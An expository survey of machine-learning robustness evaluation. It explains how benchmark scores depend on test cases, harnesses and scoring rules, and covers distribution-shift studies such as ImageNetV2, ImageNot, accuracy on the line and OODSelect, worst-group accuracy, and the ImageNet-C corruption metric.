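# How far robustness metrics and benchmarks carry beyond the scenarios they were built for

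## What a robustness benchmark measures and what a robustness claim adds

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, a procedure for running a system on them, and a metric that turns the system's outputs into a number. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace the practice to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same programs on several computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s DARPA, a research agency of the US military, sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation, and other parts of AI later adopted the format.

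Robustness, loosely, is a system's ability to keep working when its circumstances change, for example when photos get blurrier, users phrase a request differently, or someone tries to trick the system. A robustness benchmark builds one or a few such disturbances into its tests. The task, the data and the kind of disturbance its designers had in mind make up the benchmark's design scenario. Readers usually care about their own scenario instead, and they are mistaken when they treat the score as a measurement of it.

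### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark score depends on the test cases, the conditions under which the system is tested, the rule for scoring each case, and the method for combining the results into one number. Consider a hypothetical program that sorts a clinic's incoming emails into "cancel", "move" and "other". The benchmark consists of ten emails from the clinic's inbox. A tester gives the program the full text of each email, accepts any answer with the right meaning, and uses the percentage of correct answers as the score. The program gets nine right and scores 90%. Its one mistake is on one of the three emails written by a relative on a patient's behalf. In the table, these four parts of the benchmark are changed one at a time.

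| Part | What the tester changes | Result | What the number now describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Ten emails from another clinic | 60% | Sorting for patients who write differently |
| Test conditions | The program receives only the first two lines | 80% | Sorting with part of the text missing |
| Scoring rule | The answer must match the label exactly, so "cancellation" fails | 70% | Sorting and obedience to a format, mixed together |
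| Aggregation | The score is the lowest share in any group of senders | 67% | Sorting for the worst-served group |

The program is the same in every row, and none of the five numbers is a mistake.

Scores on published benchmarks also depend on the test cases and the test conditions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions is poor evidence of how well it solves problems with large numbers. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested every model on every question under several configurations of the harness, the code that presents questions to a model and reads its answers. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% under one configuration and 89% under another.

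A system's benchmark score depends partly on how researchers apply the scoring rule. BLEU, a standard metric for machine translation, compares a system's output with a human translation. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) report in *Are We Learning Yet?* that settings researchers often leave unstated, such as lowercasing the text, can together change a BLEU score by up to 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, first and second place were 0.14 points apart.

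*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), aggregates repeated runs with a metric for whether an agent succeeds k times in a row. If c of n runs succeeded, the score is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. An agent with eight successes in ten runs has an average of 80%, but for k = 8 it scores 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is too low if the agent's true success rate is 80% and the runs are independent, since 0.8⁸ is about 17%. Ten runs are too few to estimate this chance reliably. But both figures are far below 80%, which a customer-service manager would want to know and couldn't see from the average alone.

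### The form of a robustness claim

"The program is robust" looks like a statement about one thing. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that it is really about a relation and that it stays vague until the speaker fills in the gaps. Their definition has four ingredients. The target T is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier M is whatever changes. The domain D is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance α is the amount of movement in the target that one is willing to accept. T is then robust to M if, for every m in D,

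d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d measures distance, and "do" means that someone actively sets M to the value m. For the email program, T could be its accuracy, M the wording of the emails, D all typing errors and rephrasings that preserve the meaning, and α five percentage points.

The words "for every" make this a worst-case definition. People who call a system robust often mean only that it does well on average, so a usable claim has to specify whether it holds on average or in the worst case, as well as the system, the property, the changes, and the degree. "Scores 90% on benchmark B" differs from "is robust" on all five points. Any judgement on whether a benchmark is sufficient also has to start by specifying them.

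A benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold, the harness that gives it tools and manages its steps, but a robustness claim is usually about the model alone. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. On medium-difficulty tasks, Anthropic's Opus model scored 84% with its best scaffold and 56% with its worst. Stronger models were no less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

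Robustness is also a different property from test accuracy, because it describes how well a system maintains its accuracy rather than how high that accuracy is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness as accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks with or without the disturbance scores 1, yet most users would prefer the first agent. The ratio is a sensible metric only when read alongside ordinary accuracy, which it was meant to factor out.

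The same experiments show why a robustness claim must name the changes it covers. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks while injecting tool failures, altering data formats, and rewording each task five times. Most models scored close to the maximum under tool failures and altered formats. Scores varied widely when tasks were reworded, and many models lost accuracy even though the task was the same. Someone who tested only for tool failures would have called most of these models robust.

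Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's remark that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom might want 99%. A benchmark can show that a model is 90% accurate, but whether that is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do, and no dataset contains that information.

### Distribution shift, averages and worst cases

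Many of the changes that matter in practice are distribution shifts, which are differences between the data used to train or test a system and the data it later receives. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with such shifts. In one, a model learns to recognise tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new slides from the same hospitals (in-distribution) but 70.3% on slides from a hospital absent from its training data (out-of-distribution).

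The shift may not explain the whole drop, because the new hospital's slides might be harder for any model. Koh and colleagues raise this problem, and where they had enough data they addressed it by training a second model on a mixture that included the new setting and testing it there as well. On the task of detecting wheat heads in photos of fields, the model trained on data that included the new regions scored 63.3%, and the model trained without them scored 49.6%. This gap is better evidence of the shift's effect than the original drop is. These results don't show how often shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped and left out others on which it did not.

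Another kind of failure is poor performance on a particular group, which averages hide. On another of the ten datasets, which concerns toxic online comments, the standard model was right 92.2% of the time overall but only 56.0% of the time on the worst-performing demographic group, not much better than a coin toss. A training method that concentrates on the worst group raised its accuracy to 70.0%. On the task of recognising animals at new camera sites, however, the same method lowered the score from 31.0 to 23.9, so a method that helps with one kind of shift can do harm under another.

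The worst case can also refer to versions of a single test case. Suppose the clinic's tester adds a mistyped and a reworded version of each of the ten original emails. The program sorts nine originals, eight mistyped versions and seven reworded ones correctly, but only six emails come out right in all three versions. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for the two ways of summing this up. With N tasks, M versions of each, and s = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

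average success = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ sᵢₘ

worst-case success = (1/N) Σᵢ minₘ sᵢₘ

The program's average score is 24/30 (80%), and its worst-case score is 6/10 (60%). Each version the tester adds can lower the worst-case score but never raise it. A worst-case score covers only the changes the tester tried, so it means little without a list of them.

### Scores that transfer and rankings that transfer

Suppose three models score 90, 85 and 80 on one benchmark and 70, 65 and 60 on another. The ranking has transferred, but the scores have not. The ranking is enough for someone who must pick one of the three, but a clinic that needs nine emails in ten to reach the right desk also needs the scores to transfer.

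Model rankings often carry over from one benchmark to another even when scores would not. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for library cataloguing, compared its ranking of embedding models (which turn texts into lists of numbers) with the rankings on two benchmarks of natural data. In an early comparison, the rank correlations were 0.877 and 0.777, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation between the two natural benchmarks was higher, at 0.958.

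The evidence for agents is less reassuring. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree when only the scaffold changes. Agreement was 0.852 on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the interval for the second figure runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true value could be much higher. Even the weaker kind of transfer therefore needs checking, sometimes within a single benchmark.

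### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity, a term borrowed from psychology and the social sciences, is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. Liao, Taori and colleagues describe image classifiers that seemed to diagnose collapsed lungs from X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and the classifiers had learned to detect the drain. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. When researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant subsets, which showed that the original score had measured how well the classifiers detected drains.

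External validity is how far a finding holds outside the setting where it was tested. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) recounts that question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of Wikipedia passages, did poorly on Reddit posts and *New York Times* articles.

Authors do not always separate construct validity from external validity, and Raji and colleagues class the first as a form of the second. But a score can have either one without the other. A SQuAD score may reflect skill at reading Wikipedia and still not predict how well a model reads Reddit. The X-ray score might have held up at a hundred hospitals, if all of them X-rayed patients after treatment, without measuring the ability to diagnose. Testing on more datasets helps with the X-ray problem only if some of the new datasets lack the shortcut.

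Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Can a benchmark stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure broad abilities, because every dataset is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". Somebody also chose what went into it, often for convenience. The makers of GLUE, a well-known test of language understanding, informally asked colleagues for proposals, received 30, and filtered them for practical matters such as licensing. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photos that many researchers treated as a test of visual recognition in general, drew 45% of its images from the United States and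 about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues think that making such collections bigger would not solve the problem. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis.

Liao, Taori and Schmidt draw a more practical lesson from similar failures, which is that researchers can measure whether performance on one combination of dataset and metric carries over to another, but too few do. The results so far vary with the pair. According to their 2021 review, progress on ImageNet has gone along with progress on CIFAR-10, another collection of everyday images, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy are not likely to do better on chest X-rays. Of the 103 papers they sampled, more than 65% evaluated on three datasets or fewer, which leaves most such pairs unexamined.

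The two sides overlap, since Raji is a co-author of that review. The disagreement is over whether results from many datasets can add up to a general claim. The empirical approach seems more useful for a robustness claim that states its range of changes, because an evaluator can sample that range and check whether the claim holds. The objection from Raji and colleagues is hard to answer when nobody can say what the range is, as when a model is called "robust" without further qualification.

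Recent work has strengthened the case for transfer between benchmarks. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's remaining benchmark scores from its results on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. In a related test, the predicted scores correctly ranked 92.1% of model pairs that were at least five points apart. But the method learns from existing leaderboards, so it can only predict scores on benchmarks that already have results for other models, and not how well a model would handle a clinic's inbox.

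## Image classification accuracy on newly collected data

Researchers have collected several new datasets largely to check scores on ImageNet. In the standard version of ImageNet, a model sees a photo and picks one of 1,000 labels, such as "Irish terrier". On new photos, models have ranked in much the same order but with lower accuracy. It is harder to tell whether they recognise objects by the right features, and recent work suggests that most of the usual test sets could not have shown this either way.

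### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set of 10,000 photos, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr photos uploaded in about the same period as the originals, matched the original search queries, and paid workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels under the same instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories.

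Every model was less accurate on the new photos, and on ImageNet the drops were about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the models' ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152 came 21st on both test sets, and VGG-19 slipped from 43rd to 44th. The model in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but this change means little because both scored 72.2% on the new photos.

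Researchers had been tuning models on the same test photos for years, so overfitting to those photos was the obvious suspect. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate L into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the larger populations of photos they were drawn from. L(S) − L(D) is overfitting to the old test photos, L(D) − L(D′) is a systematic difference between the two kinds of photo, and L(D′) − L(S′) is chance variation in drawing the new sample. Chance cannot explain much, since accuracy on a sample of 10,000 photos falls within about one percentage point of the true value 95% of the time.

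If overfitting were to blame, the newest models should have gained the least on the new photos, because they came out of the most tuning. They gained the most:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each percentage point of improvement on the original ImageNet photos corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest photos from their pool of candidates, the models almost recovered their original scores. This detail of how the photos were filtered changed accuracy by as much as the field had gained, by their estimate, in roughly five years.

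### Rankings on less similar datasets

ImageNetV2 has the same source, labels and annotation method as ImageNet, so it is one of the mildest tests of whether accuracy carries over to new data. Later studies used data that differed more from the original.

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) had already tested whether ImageNet accuracy predicts how useful a network is as a starting point for other tasks. They adapted 16 ImageNet-trained networks to 12 other image datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new task was 0.99 when they kept the network's learned features fixed, and 0.96 when they retrained the whole network. However, starting from an ImageNet-trained network barely helped on two small datasets that require fine distinctions. Several common training tricks also raised ImageNet accuracy slightly while making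 the fixed features much worse for other tasks. Someone who used ImageNet accuracy to choose between two versions of the same network could therefore pick the worse one for a new task, despite the near-perfect correlation across all 16.

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023), Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, selecting images by their captions alone. ImageNet's annotators had instead looked at each candidate photo and decided whether it fitted the label. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new dataset, LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that people who look at a photo before accepting it tend to keep stereotypical examples, whereas a caption contains too little information to select so narrowly. In support of this, they found that LAIONet's images resembled one another significantly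 less than ImageNet's did in almost two-thirds of the categories, and that models did poorly in the categories where LAIONet was more varied.

The most drastic test is ImageNot (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in nearly everything except size. It has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, and none of the categories appears in ImageNet. A program picked the images from LAION by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and no human checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a classifier correctly identifies an image's source 97% of the time.

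Because ImageNot's labels differ from ImageNet's, Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on ImageNot's training images and tested them on held-out ImageNot images. They took the ImageNet order from models that other people had trained on ImageNet. They set the same tuning budget for all nine designs in advance, because an experimenter who knows the expected order might otherwise keep adjusting a model until its rank matched. The nine designs came out in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Across the designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

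### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both studies, and Salaudeen argue that a good benchmark should above all give stable rankings, and that accuracy figures are secondary. On this view, a researcher who concludes from the drop from 85% to 60% that ImageNet results don't generalise is judging by the less important measure. If a different dataset had been the standard one in the 2010s, the field would probably have adopted much the same designs. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on this line of research, describes the benchmark as the only mechanism that moderates what researchers do. A benchmark needs only to rank ideas correctly for researchers to decide which ones to keep.

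This seems right for tracking progress, but Salaudeen and Hardt themselves note that in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments with networks trained from scratch, rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets. Nine designs spread over a decade are also easier to rank than nine close competitors, and most people have to compare close competitors. The error bars overlapped for several of the best designs trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

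The argument is less useful to someone who needs the scores to transfer as well, such as a wildlife agency that has to find 90% of the lynx in its photos. Salaudeen and Hardt accept this and say their result should not be extended to using benchmarks to measure a model's capabilities.

Their experiment also doesn't test robustness to distribution shift, which is how well a trained network performs on data unlike its training data. Each network trained on ImageNot was tested on images from ImageNot, so any misleading pattern in the training images was also in the test images, and relying on it would have raised the score. The experiment does show that progress in network design carries over to new datasets.

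### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line, so in-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy. This pattern is known as accuracy on the line.

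The line is straightest on stretched axes. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a trend on ordinary axes has to bend as it nears the top. Miller and colleagues applied the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The pattern is then

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

As an invented example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy gets 69.1% on the shifted data, a loss of 15 points. A model with 97.7% gets 93.3%, a loss of about 4 points.

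R² measures the fit and is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line. It was 0.996 for 219 models going from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 models on a satellite-image task where the new test used images from different years and scored each model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along the line but not off it.

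If the line holds, a developer can choose between models on a standard test set and expect the winner to be the best under shift too, without collecting any shifted data. Spurious correlations also seemed to be rarely a problem in practice, because a model that owed its high score to a pattern peculiar to the training data should do badly on new data and fall below the line, and few models did. Effective robustness, a measure of how far a model sits above the line, was developed from the same finding.

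*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had earlier reported a similar result. It compared nine algorithms, several of them designed to handle distribution shift, on seven datasets that each included several sources of data, such as photos and sketches. Ordinary training, when done carefully, performed as well as the best of these algorithms.

Miller and colleagues also reported limits to the pattern. On tumour slides from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50%, which is chance on this task, and 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. On animal photos from new camera sites, R² was 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those that were not. Predicting a model's accuracy at a particular hospital from its in-distribution accuracy also requires a and b for that hospital,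 and estimating them takes labelled slides from it and several models to run on them.

### When a shift can expose a shortcut

A less comforting explanation for the line is that the shifted test sets left the shortcuts intact. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular test sets have this problem. They call a test set misspecified if researchers use it to measure robustness to spurious correlations but its shift doesn't make those correlations harmful. Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. If the cows in its training photos usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, the model may learn to recognise grass. Testing it on photos from another country won't reveal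 this if the cows there also stand on grass.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, puts one such condition in words: outside the training distribution, the misleading correlation must either reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. A simple way to write the requirement is to compare a model f that uses only stable features, such as the animal's shape, with a model g that also uses the background:

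accuracy of g > accuracy of f in distribution
accuracy of g < accuracy of f out of distribution

The first line makes the shortcut tempting, and the second makes the test punish it.

A small example shows how weak "sufficiently weak" has to be. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer on 80% of photos, whatever the background. In the training photos, the background matches the animal 95% of the time. Each model goes by the background on a share w of the photos and by the shape on the rest. Model A never uses the background, B uses it on 20% of photos and C on 40%. If the background matches the animal in a share p of the photos, then

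accuracy = 0.8 × (1 − w) + p × w = 0.8 + w × (p − 0.8)

| Photos | Background matches animal (p) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training photos | 95% | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Slightly shifted | 90% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| More shifted | 70% | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| Reversed | 10% | 80% | 66% | 52% |

With a slight shift, the background is a worse guide than before, and the models that lean on it still come out ahead. An evaluator who plotted these results against the training-like row would see a rising line and might conclude that there was no shortcut. The order flips once p falls below 80%, the accuracy of the shape. Writing q for that accuracy, the condition in this example is

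p in distribution > q > p out of distribution

Relying on the background can therefore lower accuracy even if the correlation doesn't reverse. At 70%, the background still points to the right animal more often than not, but the shape is now a better guide.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They then audited the leading datasets, which according to Stanford HAI came from WILDS and from DomainBed, the collection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled. Most still show the line, which suggests that most are misspecified for this purpose. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues list the few that pass and suggest looking for more in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old correlations.

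A line alone does not show that a test set is bad. In the theory, the line must hold for every possible model, but an audit can only examine models that someone has trained. Suppose three models all use the background on 40% of photos and differ only in how well they read shapes, at 70%, 80% and 90%. They score 80%, 86% and 92% on the training-like photos, and 46%, 52% and 58% on the reversed photos. These scores form a perfect rising line because all three models rely on the background equally, even though relying on it lowers accuracy on the reversed photos. An audit could therefore reject a good test set if its models were too similar in how much they relied on the shortcut.

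The choice of training data matters as well. ColoredMNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the label, with a strength and direction the designer can set. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), methods did well on data with the correlation in the usual direction and badly on data where it was 90% reversed. Adding training data with an 80% reversed correlation largely closed the gap, while adding data with a weaker correlation in the usual direction did not. The reversed test data penalised reliance on colour only when the training data contained nothing similar, so whether a dataset is well specified has to be judged for the training and test data together.

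ImageNetV2 still suited the question Recht and colleagues used it to answer, which was whether ten years of progress came from overfitting. They needed photos with the same correlations as the originals to test this. The criticism applies to people who take a model's position on the line as evidence that it doesn't use shortcuts.

### Subsets where better models do worse

A test set can show a rising line even if it contains many cases where a shortcut fails. Suppose that, of 1,000 slightly shifted photos from the example, 900 have a matching background and 100 do not. Model C gets 88% of the 900 right and 48% of the 100, while model A gets 80% of each. C is more accurate overall, at 84% to A's 80%, but it is 32 points less accurate on the 100 photos of cows on sand and camels on grass.

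Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases in real test sets, where usually nobody has recorded the background. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. It records each model's in-distribution accuracy and which of the shifted test cases it gets right. Then it searches for a subset of a chosen size S on which the two kinds of accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible:

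minimise corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the subset), with S cases in the subset

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each case a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, and adds a penalty if they don't sum to S. The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test set | Cases | Largest such subset | Share |
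|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects, new photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wild animals at a new camera site (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
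| Sketches of objects, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected ones. A hospital whose patients resembled that subset would tend to get worse results by buying the model with the higher benchmark score. However, the X-rays are the only case where the subset covers more than half of the test set, and almost nothing similar appears in the sketches. The table includes no version of ImageNet, so these results don't overturn the ImageNetV2 findings. In the conference version of their abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say only that the usual positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging.

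### Is a selected subset fair evidence?

An obvious objection is that anyone who searches 71,433 X-rays will, by chance alone, find some on which better models do worse.

To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and calculated the correlations with another, so a subset that only reflected quirks of the first group would not have passed the test. The correlations were still negative. On the X-rays they remained negative, though weaker, when the two groups came from different families of network. The researchers also tested random subsets, which kept the full set's strong positive correlation, and subsets of the cases that most models got wrong, which had correlations near zero. OODSelect therefore isn't just selecting hard cases. These results are good evidence that the pattern comes from the images and that other models trained on the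 same data will show it too.

The result is weaker evidence that shortcuts cause the pattern, because wrong labels could also cause it. If an X-ray labelled "no finding" shows disease, the models that are best at reading X-rays will be marked wrong most often, so a search for images on which better models do worse will select that X-ray. The comparison with the hardest cases doesn't rule out wrong labels, because it covers only images that nearly every model gets wrong. A radiologist could settle much of the question by relabelling a sample of the selected X-rays.

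What the selected images have in common would also help to show whether a model is using a shortcut. At the new camera site, the method left out bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight and kept partly hidden ones and infrared shots, which fits a model that relies on daylight. The X-ray results are less clear. A label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung's lining applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all of them. This difference is statistically significant but does not identify a recognisable kind of patient. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. One answer for the everyday photos was "x-ray or radiographic", and the researchers concede that the results were inconsistent.

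Even if shortcuts explain every subset, a subset's size doesn't measure how often users will run into the problem, because no hospital receives patients in the proportions that OODSelect selected. A subset with 77% of the X-rays also doesn't mean that better models fail on 77% of X-rays. The correlation describes the subset as a whole, and many images in it may not show the pattern. The method supports the claim that an average obscures a reversal. To know whether the reversal matters for a given hospital, one has to find out what the affected patients have in common and count how many of them the hospital treats.

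Some researchers would question whether a correlation that holds on average should count as spurious. If cows appear with grass nearly everywhere, a model that uses grass to identify them will be right more often. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that such a model still harms the people or cases for which the correlation fails, and that a link between occupation and gender, for example, can persist in both training and test data because the bias is widespread in the world. Average accuracy is the right measure if only the total number of errors matters, but not if someone has promised that the system works for every group.

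Whether the subsets test robustness also depends on the models' training data. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned web images, accuracy on the original data and on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models were never trained specifically on the original data. Both sets may be new to the models, or both may have been in their training data. Mayilvahanan et al. (2025, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They trained such models on datasets built to separate natural images from renditions such as drawings, and found that examples from the tested domain in the training data explained a significant part of the models' performance. A shift benchmark built for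 ImageNet models may therefore involve no shift for a model trained on web images.

### Worst-group accuracy and other supplementary metrics

Average accuracy can hide the effect of shortcuts, so a claim about them also needs another metric, usually worst-group accuracy. This is the model's accuracy on the group of test cases where it does worst.

On the 1,000 cow and camel photos, grouped by whether the background matches, model A scores 80% and model C scores 48%, which reverses the ranking by average accuracy.

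The result depends on the choice of groups. Grouping the photos by animal alone would put cows on grass together with cows on sand, and if both animals were equally affected, model C would get 84% for each, which would hide the problem. The groups have to combine the label with the suspected shortcut. For the collapsed-lung classifiers that had learned to detect chest drains, the important group is patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. Worst-group scores don't expose shortcuts automatically. In their satellite task, Miller and colleagues scored models by their worst region and still found a nearly perfect line.

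Small groups make the metric noisy. With 100 photos in the group, model C's 48% has a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 58%. Taking the minimum also biases the result downward, because it tends to select a group that scored low by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 groups of 50 photos, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be around 70%. An evaluator should therefore fix the groups in advance, report their sizes and give all the scores, so that readers can see whether the worst group stands out. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count such subgroup scores among the evidence that can support or undermine a conclusion drawn from a benchmark.

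When the shortcut is unknown or unrecorded, OODSelect can suggest where to look. It can require training up to 4,200 models for one dataset, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released the subsets they found, so others can report accuracy on them alongside the usual average. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, suggests that a hospital that finds such a subset can use it to improve the model for its own patients.

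Results on the tumour slides varied from one training run to another, which is a reason to test several runs on the new hospital's data. In the LAIONet results, accuracy fell most in the categories with the most varied images, so it is worth reporting the share of images recognised in each category. To support a claim about accuracy itself, such as that a model recognises 90% of lynx, the wildlife agency needs labelled photos from its own cameras, including enough of lynx at night and of lynx half hidden behind trees to score each group separately.

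## Scores from artificial image corruptions and attacks

Collecting and labelling new photos is slow and expensive, so many robustness scores for image classifiers come from tests on already labelled photos that have been altered, for example with blur, artificial snow or pixel changes chosen by an attacker. In 2020, a large comparison found that these scores were weak predictors of how accurately models classify photos that differ in natural ways. Later studies found closer agreement, partly because they measured something different.

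### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photos. They include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and light effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, from negligible to severe, so every photo has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to measure how well models perform on new ones.

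Some corruptions do more damage than others. To put them on a common scale, the benchmark's metric divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If E is the share of photos that a model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

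The division affects the result more than one might expect. The table shows this with two invented models and AlexNet's real errors on two of the corruptions, averaged over the five severities. Impulse noise looks like the black and white specks on an old television picture, but in colour.

| Model | Error, brightness | Error, impulse noise | Plain average | mCE on these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
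| AlexNet | 56.5% | 92.3% | 74.4% | 100 |
| Model A | 30% | 80% | 55% | 69.9 |
| Model B | 40% | 68% | 54% | 72.2 |

Model A's corruption errors are 30/56.5 = 53.1% and 80/92.3 = 86.7%, which average 69.9%. Model B's are 70.8% and 73.7%. B makes fewer mistakes, but A has the better mCE because a percentage point of error on noise, where AlexNet did much worse, counts only 61% as much as a point on brightness. The choice of baseline decides which model wins in this example, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary model that is always wrong, which would give the plain average. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method, reports both the plain average and the mCE, so readers can check whether the order depends on AlexNet.

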